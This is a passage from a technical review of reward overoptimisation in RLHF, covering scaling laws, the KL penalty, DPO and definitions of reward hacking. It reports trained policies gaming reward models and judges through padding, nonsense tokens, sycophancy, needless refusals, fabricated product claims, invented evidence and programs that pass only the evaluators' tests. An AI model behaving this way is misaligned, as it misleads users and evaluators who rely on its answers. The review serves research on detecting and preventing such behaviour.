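Each peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b · d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it is a − b − b · log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Putting these distances back into the laws gives the height of each peak. The last row comes from setting the gold reward itself to zero, which happens at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

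The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the law still held. The reinforcement learning law is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the reference policy, as the researchers acknowledge. They tried forms with a finite slope there, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

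The exponential in the second column makes the location of the peak very sensitive to the constants. With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.15, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 106 nats. Lowering b by 7%, to 0.14, moves the peak 61% higher, to 171 nats. This sensitivity is a good reason not to reuse a KL budget from another project.

Gao and colleagues relate the two constants to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy reward then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. Gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, half as fast if the variances are equal, but it never falls. Noise can therefore account for a low value of a, but not for the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and most of b, to the proxy's errors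 on responses unlike its training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the paper lists the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected as n grew. At n = 10 the answer was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability", with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model thus rated the pothole above the sponge, although most people would not.

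Later theory supports the single hump. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n or KL divergence increases. The reward can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so a poor result at small n doesn't rule out improvement at larger n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound on performance for a softened version of best-of-n, which samples high-scoring candidates more often without always taking the top one. The bound has a term that grows as selection becomes sharper and an error term that also grows with sharpness whenever the proxy is wrong, so some intermediate sharpness is best.

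### What moves the peak

Larger reward models postponed the decline. Gao and colleagues held the policy and data constant and found that a single value of *a* fitted all their reinforcement learning runs, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. By the formulas in the table, a smaller *b* makes the peak later and higher. Describing the same plots in *Lecture 9*, Lambert says that gold reward peaks later with larger proxies and then falls much less steeply than with small ones.

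Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, though no simple formula emerged for how a and b depended on the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

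Reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL as best-of-n, by Lambert's reading of the plots. Best-of-n only chooses among samples from the reference policy. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous policy, and some of the resulting changes increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward. A KL of 10 nats is therefore very large for best-of-n but may be very small for PPO.

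The law for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what developers gain by refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons during a run. Suppose they do so k times and the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round. Adding up the rounds gives a gold reward of

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

which exceeds the single-round result by b · d · log k. The peak moves out to k times the original distance and is k times as high. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and the researchers expect the estimate to fail when the rounds become very short.

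### The penalty as early stopping

All the reinforcement learning runs described so far had a penalty coefficient of zero. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied this coefficient, β, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty did not protect quality in its own right. A run with a strong penalty settled at some divergence, while an unpenalised run passed through the same divergence with about the same gold reward and kept going. The researchers describe the penalty's effect as akin to early stopping.

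The idealised training run in the previous section behaves in this way. At every moment, its policy is the optimal policy for some coefficient larger than β, so runs with different penalties pass through the same series of policies and differ only in how fast they move and where they stop. The real runs differed from this in one respect. The penalty made PPO more efficient at raising the proxy reward, so at a given divergence the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward, but their gold reward was no higher.

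The finding narrows the claim that weak regularisation causes reward hacking. In this experiment, a small β was harmful only when training continued long enough for the policy to move too far from the reference. A developer who finds a policy well past the peak could have avoided the problem with a larger β or fewer training steps. Both remedies require knowing roughly where the peak is, and too strong a penalty forfeits improvement, as does stopping too soon. In practice, a penalty has the advantage that the run settles by itself, so the developer doesn't have to stop it at the right moment.

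PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update, which slows its drift from the reference policy even at β = 0, so it would be a mistake to conclude that regularisation is unnecessary. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to produce less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. They also warn that the result on penalties could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default PPO settings and tested one policy size and one proxy size.

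Other work partly disagrees. Lambert's textbook says that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given KL distance, though it requires more training steps, which is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues measured. In the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, resetting the reference policy gave a much higher gold reward at about the same proxy reward, which suggests that how a policy reaches a given point can matter. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested several penalty coefficients and found that gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. When the paper's own method restricted the policy to responses like those the reward model was trained on, gold reward held up at larger divergences. If that result generalises, what matters is whether the reward model can still score the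 responses accurately, and distance is only a rough measure of that. A later section covers the related idea of replacing KL with another measure, such as the χ² divergence.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It relies on the formula from the previous section that expresses the reward through the optimal policy, r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π*. The Z terms cancel, which leaves

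loss = −E[log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function. With a small β, the log-ratios must grow further apart to produce the same gap in implied reward, so the policy moves further from the reference.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation occurs even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions (IPO and SLiC), each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the ones in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a low β, which constrains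 the policy only loosely, often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse as their divergence kept growing. β therefore had a clear effect on where a run ended up on this curve.

The law that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the same form as the best-of-n law, fit about as well. The data support the rise and later fall in win rate as KL grows more firmly than they support either formula.

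Model size mattered more here than in the experiments with a separate reward model. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest at the same settings and began to decline almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a small policy is also a small reward model, whereas Gao and colleagues could vary the two sizes separately. Smaller models also relied more on simple features. When Rafailov and colleagues predicted a response's log-ratio from its length alone, the fit was closest for the 1-billion-parameter model. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the curve but did not stop the overoptimisation.

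They trace the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the dataset holds two comparisons. One person preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever those two responses have equal probability. A policy that gives them 50% each achieves this, but so does one that gives them 5% each and puts the remaining 90% on the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many different policies reach the same minimum loss. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

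A weak constraint can also be the best available choice. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating pairs of stories and a judge model picks the better one in each pair. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Of the five values of β they tried, the smallest, 0.002, gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 on the Elo scale used for chess players, compared with 357 for the largest, 0.1. The recorded divergences at those peaks were only 0.887 and 0.061, so every run was probably still in the range where the gold rating rises with divergence. The divergences are approximate because the surviving records had been smoothed, and some of them are negative.

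In the same project, the results depended heavily on the judge. At a fixed β of 0.02, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge that reasons before its verdict peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. With a judge of the same size that answered immediately, the policy reached 961. Yet the reasoning judge had agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Policy size also mattered, in contrast to Gao and colleagues' result. Under the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. The two findings are not strictly comparable, because a larger policy may move further from the reference in each step.

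Even the high ratings are somewhat doubtful. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories in one of the best-rated sets from a 4-billion-parameter policy opened with the same line. A different, larger judge also compared the peak outputs from the two kinds of training. Those from training with the immediate-answer judge won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the gold judge's preference for them.

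### How much divergence the comparisons can support

The curves above are for a given reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias asked how the KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

Their theoretical model has a large pool of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant, and the reference policy chooses among the relevant responses without any knowledge of their rewards, so it averages μ. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Whatever training method the developer uses, the average gain over the reference policy can't exceed

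σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice and keeps the smaller bound. The first bound comes from the divergence. A general inequality says that, for a policy K nats away from the original one, the average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the original policy. Applied to t times the reward's excess over μ, with normally distributed rewards, it gives

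gain ≤ K/t + t · σ²/2 for every t > 0

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ · √(2K). The same square-root growth appears in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses, of which on average no more than 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the top response among the roughly 2pM that the comparisons cover. The expected maximum of that many normal variables exceeds their mean by at most σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

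As a numerical case, let p be 1%. With 100,000 comparisons, 2pM = 2,000 and log(2,001) = 7.60.

| Comparisons (M) | KL budget (K) | log(1 + 2pM) | Upper bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 7.60 | 2.00σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 7.60 | 3.90σ |
| 100,000 | 50 | 7.60 | 3.90σ |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 9.90 | 4.45σ |

At 2 nats, the KL budget limits improvement, so raising it can help. Beyond 7.6 nats, the limit comes from the amount of data, and even a budget of 50 nats does not increase the bound. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by log 10, or 2.3 nats, and the bound by 14%. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pM). A budget that grows more slowly misses possible improvement, and one that grows faster risks overoptimisation.

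The bound levels off but never falls, so it does not by itself predict a decline in quality. The researchers also prove that a developer who picks the right pairs to compare can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and the amount of data are large. In that construction, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder does no harm on average. Real reward models are not so well calibrated. They give confident scores to responses that their data barely cover, so using the surplus budget to optimise against them can reduce quality.

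To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, and the gold model compared them in 300,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, to find the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward.

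For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak reward and a line in log M explained 99.0%, and the test could not distinguish the two. Lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%, which rules out these faster kinds of growth. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M. The researchers also repeated the experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, and with a method that reweights the 8,192 samples by the exponential formula for the optimal policy. Across all ten combinations, the √(log M) line explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

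These fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. The rule is also easier to use for estimating changes in the budget than its absolute level, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. If p were 0.01% in the numerical case instead of 1%, the useful budget would be 3.0 nats instead of 7.6. Assuming independent rewards is also a strong assumption, since a reward model is useful because it generalises to responses that nobody has compared, and p captures this only crudely. The experiments also did not train any policies. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of 8.0 nats, but PPO needs far more KL to achieve the same improvement, so a developer who stopped a PPO run at 8.0 nats might give up most of the available improvement.

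## What policies learn to do when the penalty is too weak

A falling gold reward shows that answers are getting worse, but not how. Researchers who read the outputs report nonsense, padding, stock formats, flattery, needless refusals and wrong answers that sound right. Each raises the score through some error in the reward model, but a stronger penalty works far better against some than against others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what they target, from surface features of the text to the tools and test files in an agent's environment. Sorting them by how often the reference policy already behaves that way is more useful for judging what the penalty can do.

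### Rare and common exploits

Making an occasional behaviour constant, and changing nothing else, costs log(1/p) nats, where p is the behaviour's frequency under the reference policy. As before, that comes to 13.8 nats for a response, say a nonsense string, that turns up once in a million tries. For flattery that the reference policy already produces in 30% of its responses, it is only 1.2. Suppose that the reward model overrates flattery by one point and the nonsense by three. The formula for the optimal policy gives these frequencies, taking each case separately and scoring all other responses at 0:

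| β | Flattery | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.0004% |
| 1 | 54% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 14% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As β falls, the nonsense stays negligible until β is close to 0.25 and then abruptly takes over, so any β well above that suppresses it. Flattery has no such threshold and has already become more common at β = 2. Holding it to 35% would take a β of about 4.4. At that β, a good habit with the same initial frequency and the same one-point reward would also be held to 35%, because the penalty depends only on probabilities.

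Extra length can incur an even smaller penalty. Suppose the reference policy has a 20% chance of stopping after each sentence, so that it writes five sentences on average. A policy that halves this chance writes ten on average. Its divergence from the reference policy is log(0.1/0.2) + 9 · log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.37 nats, provided the extra sentences are ones the reference policy would have written if it had kept going. At β = 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.04 points of reward.

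### Nonsense, off-topic replies and fooled judges

The garbled Reddit summaries and the "easily easily easily" continuations described earlier are the clearest cases of rare exploits. Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty and saw the worst text under the heaviest optimisation, while Ziegler and colleagues' run used no penalty. Lambert also describes early chat models that kept repeating the word "Javascript". He attributes this to rare tokens that trigger artefacts in the reward model, but gives no penalty coefficient for it.

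Errors on such text differ from one reward model to the next. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models in each set were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The researchers then trained policies at several penalty strengths and had the summarisation reward models rank the outputs. The rankings agreed less and less as training went on, and agreement fell most with weak penalties. A high score far from the reference policy may therefore reflect a quirk of the one reward model used in training. In one example, a single reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, an error that combining the scores of five models could correct.

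Language models used as judges have similar flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. One judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. However, only 19 of the 174,760 responses from the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind. With so little to reinforce, no exploit took hold within 300 steps, even without a KL penalty.

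The researchers then planted the patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and trained again without a penalty. At least one pattern took hold in 12 of 33 runs. In each of those 12, the first to take hold was the pattern with the highest "exposure", meaning its frequency under the starting policy multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate took hold first in only six. No pattern took hold if it began with fewer than 1.92 rewarded responses per training step of 256 responses. At a 63% acceptance rate, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses begins with about 6.5 rewarded responses per step, and one that makes up 0.3% begins with about 0.5.

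All 12 takeovers happened on hard problems. GRPO scores each response relative to its group, so if a "{" is the only accepted response out of eight, its normalised reward is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response gets only about 0.5. Some first exploits later gave way to another pattern that the judge accepted more often.

Planting the patterns also changed their distance from the reference policy. At their natural frequency, always writing one of them would cost at least 9.1 nats, but for a pattern at 4% the cost is 3.2. With β = 0.1 and a judge that awards one point for a correct answer, these costs come to 0.91 and 0.32 points. A few contaminated fine-tuning examples can therefore turn an expensive exploit into an affordable one. Lyu and colleagues ran no penalised version, so this is only a prediction of what a penalty would have done. (A later section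 covers a run in which Ackermann and colleagues' policy exploited its judge.)

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three tasks: general questions with human preference labels (WebGPT), technical questions ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversations with synthetic labels (RLCD). They sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. Any gain within the bands came from something other than length. They used a penalty coefficient of 0.04, then tripled it.

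| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after, β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens after, β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Share of reward gain due to length, β = 0.04 | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Share of reward gain due to length, β = 0.12 | 85% | 44% | 81% |

The stronger penalty greatly reduced the growth in length on WebGPT but hardly affected it on the other two tasks. It also reduced the reward gain on all three tasks, and length accounted for a similar share of the remaining gain. One would expect these results from an exploit that adds little KL divergence, although two coefficients are a small sample. Coefficients above 0.12 interfered with training.

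The reward models had exaggerated a weak preference for longer responses in their data. Always picking the longer response would match the preference label 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy examples, where length happens to predict the label, dominates the reward model's training.

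They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. With a penalty, simulated judges preferred the resulting responses over the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for normal training with the reward model. Without the penalty, the responses grew much longer and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%, but little changed on Stack. They think the penalty rules out repetitive padding, which is unlikely under the reference policy, and so pushes the policy toward more descriptive answers. The simulated judges may also favour longer responses.

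A tight KL budget can even increase a policy's reliance on length. In the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, length explained more of the variation in log-ratios when the budget was smaller, at all three model sizes. They suggest that a policy kept close to the reference policy relies on the simplest features in its data.

Some of the preference for length is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more information. Policies can also learn to write too little. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries became too wordy when the reward measured summary quality and too short when it measured factual consistency with the source.

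### Formatting and caution

In the same project, assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Combining reward models didn't prevent this, because all of them overrated these formats. The reference policy usually gives such formats a fairly high probability too, so a penalty for diverging from it does little to discourage them.

Preference tuning can change a model's format without the change being an exploit. Lambert compared open models before and after preference tuning and found that the tuned models replaced long blocks of prose with definitions, headers and numbered lists containing the same facts, which he considers easier to read. He is more critical of the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public chatbot ranking in April 2025. It gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji and came second, but the model Meta released behaved differently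 and ranked far lower. Lambert doesn't mention a penalty in his account of the episode, so it is evidence of what voters reward rather than of weak regularisation.

The cause of excessive caution is similarly unclear. In 2023, Llama 2 Chat answered a question about how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) with a refusal to help harm "any other living being". Lambert blames an overly cautious period of development more than RLHF itself, and says the problem faded quickly.

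Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, list excessive caution and redundancy among the patterns that reward models favour. They trained policies with and without a KL penalty, then used GPT-4 to compare these policies and the starting model with a policy trained by their own method. On prompts about harmlessness, the unpenalised policy lost 78% of these comparisons, the starting model 69% and the penalised policy 46%. Training without a penalty seems to have made the model worse, while training with one improved it. On summarisation, even unpenalised training improved on the starting model. These figures cover overall quality, so they don't show how much of the difference came from needless refusals.

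### Agreement with the user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how optimisation changes the rate at which a policy agrees with a user's false belief. Let p be the rate under the reference policy, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and its correcting responses. Under the optimal policy, the rate changes by

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

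When β is large, the increase in the probability of agreeing is roughly p · (1 − p)/β times the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting. The factor p · (1 − p) is largest when the reference policy agrees half the time. It is close to zero when the reference policy almost always corrects the user, so training then adds little flattery. At small β, agreement can still rise sharply in this case, because a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can dominate m₁.

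The researchers took factual questions from an existing test of sycophancy, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing responses earned the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Whether optimisation increases agreement therefore depends on the reward model. A PPO-trained model also agreed with users more than its starting model did. The researchers varied n but not the penalty coefficient.

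One explanation for sycophancy is that the people who compare responses may reward support for the user or share the user's misconception. If so, the reward model has learned its data correctly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an extremely flattering GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on users' ratings.

Newer reward models are less prone to this error, though the improvement varies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the rate was 55% for an older model built on DeBERTa, 24% and 22% for two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, and 50% for another 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI. The test measured bias in the reward models themselves and did not involve training a policy.

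Correcting one bias may also shift optimisation pressure to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that optimising a policy to exploit either length or flattery also increases the other.

### Answers that persuade without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained one version against a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each argument or ten minutes to judge each program.

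| | Story questions, specific reward | Story questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, correctness rose and the models misled evaluators far less. The experiments used PPO with common hyperparameters and didn't compare penalty strengths.

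A later replication attempt cast doubt on the story-question experiments. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models saw no story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. According to the ICLR blog post on the work, the team repeated the general-reward experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, full stories and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but again cut the stories short for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

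Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three settings and ran no human study. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original experiment exaggerates the effect because the policy had no way to earn reward by being right. The code for the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. None of this is evidence that the penalty was responsible, and neither team varied it.

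Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, using a simulated shop where the model answered questions about products. When the model had no information about a feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still identify what was true but had mostly stopped reporting it.

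The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but the rates show how little KL divergence such a change can require. If the earlier model is the reference policy, moving from 20.9% to 84.5% requires as little as 0.93 nats, and moving from 11.8% to 67.9% as little as 0.86. At β = 0.1, a gain of less than 0.1 in average reward would offset the minimum penalty for either shift.

More capable judges don't remove the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict scored higher with a gold judge than policies trained with judges that don't. This advantage depended on training the judges on the gold judge's reasoning, and Raychev and colleagues did not find it in their story-writing runs. But with enough training, a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned adversarial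 patterns that also earned high ratings from much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. The experiments compared kinds of judge rather than penalty strengths, so they don't show whether a larger β would have prevented those patterns.

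## Telling reward hacking from genuine improvement

Proxy reward and KL divergence rise in successful runs as well as in reward hacking. In the three-response example, where the reward model overrates one rare exploit, lowering β from 2 to 1 raises both and improves the policy. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises both again but leaves the policy worse than the reference policy. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of the true reward and a baseline to compare it with. Researchers have chosen different baselines, so the same run can count as reward hacking in one paper and as progress in another.

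### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average reward of a policy π. The proxy and true rewards form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the quality. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never do harm.

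"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms.

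If the robot can choose at random, the second proxy fails too. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on 60% of days, and nothing on the others, raises the proxy reward to 1.2 but lowers the true reward to 1.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomising policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

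The argument is simplest when policies can be mixed freely. Suppose the proxy and true rewards agree on the best policy and the worst one. Mixtures of those two policies reach every level of reward in between. For any third policy, one mixture matches its proxy reward and one matches its true reward. If these are different mixtures, then a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the third policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

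The theorem applies to language models because they sample their responses. It still applies under a KL budget, because it covers any set of policies that contains an open region, however small, and the policies within a given divergence of the reference policy form such a set. By this definition, practically every reward model is hackable at every β.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts high quality with a low score against a proxy as much as low quality with a high score, although training is unlikely to find behaviour of the first kind. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a particular training run may not hack a hackable proxy.

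The definition is more useful for a finite set of policies, where non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist. A training run saves a finite number of checkpoints, so we can test whether the two rewards rank any two of them in opposite orders. This is similar to asking whether the run has overoptimised, which compares the policy with its earlier peak.

### The reference policy as a threshold

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition of reward hacking that did not count every proxy as hackable. They also wanted it to exclude rewards that were never sensible, such as the negative of the true reward. A policy trained on that reward will turn out badly, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy. They also needed a threshold for how badly a policy must perform, because a mediocre policy has not obviously hacked anything.

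One definition of reward hacking uses the reference policy, also called the base policy, as its baseline. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has lower true reward than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it with no penalty has lower true reward than the reference policy.

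One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. The optimised policy parks a car on the motorway's slip road, so motorway traffic flows faster while everyone behind the parked car waits forever. Another test case is RLHF, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

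In the three-response example, the proxy is hackable because a policy that always gives the exploit has a true reward of −2, compared with 0.098 for the reference policy. The optimal policy at β = 1 optimises the same proxy without hacking it. Although hackability is a property of the reward, whether a policy hacks that reward depends partly on β.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It may be too lenient when the reference policy is poor, because a run can then exploit the reward extensively and still perform no worse than the reference policy.

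### Where the definitions disagree

A policy can be past the peak in true reward and still be better than the reference policy. In the example, this happens for β between about 0.80 and 0.56. At β = 0.65, true reward is 0.180, down from a peak of 0.205 but well above the reference policy's 0.098. The policy has overoptimised, but by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition it has not hacked its reward. A developer choosing between this policy and the reference policy should release this one, but should not weaken the penalty any further.

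The correlation between the two rewards explains the gap between the two thresholds. It is 0.87 among the reference policy's responses but 0.26 among the optimal policy's responses at β = 1, even though true reward has nearly doubled by then. The covariance of the two rewards sets the rate at which true reward changes, so true reward peaks exactly where the correlation reaches zero. At β = 0.65 the correlation is −0.31, and true reward is falling but still above the reference policy's.

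A weakening correlation between the proxy reward and the true goal does not prove that further optimisation is harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, and that a long tail of large errors favours the strong form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, in which the goal is still maximised even though the proxy no longer correlates with it.

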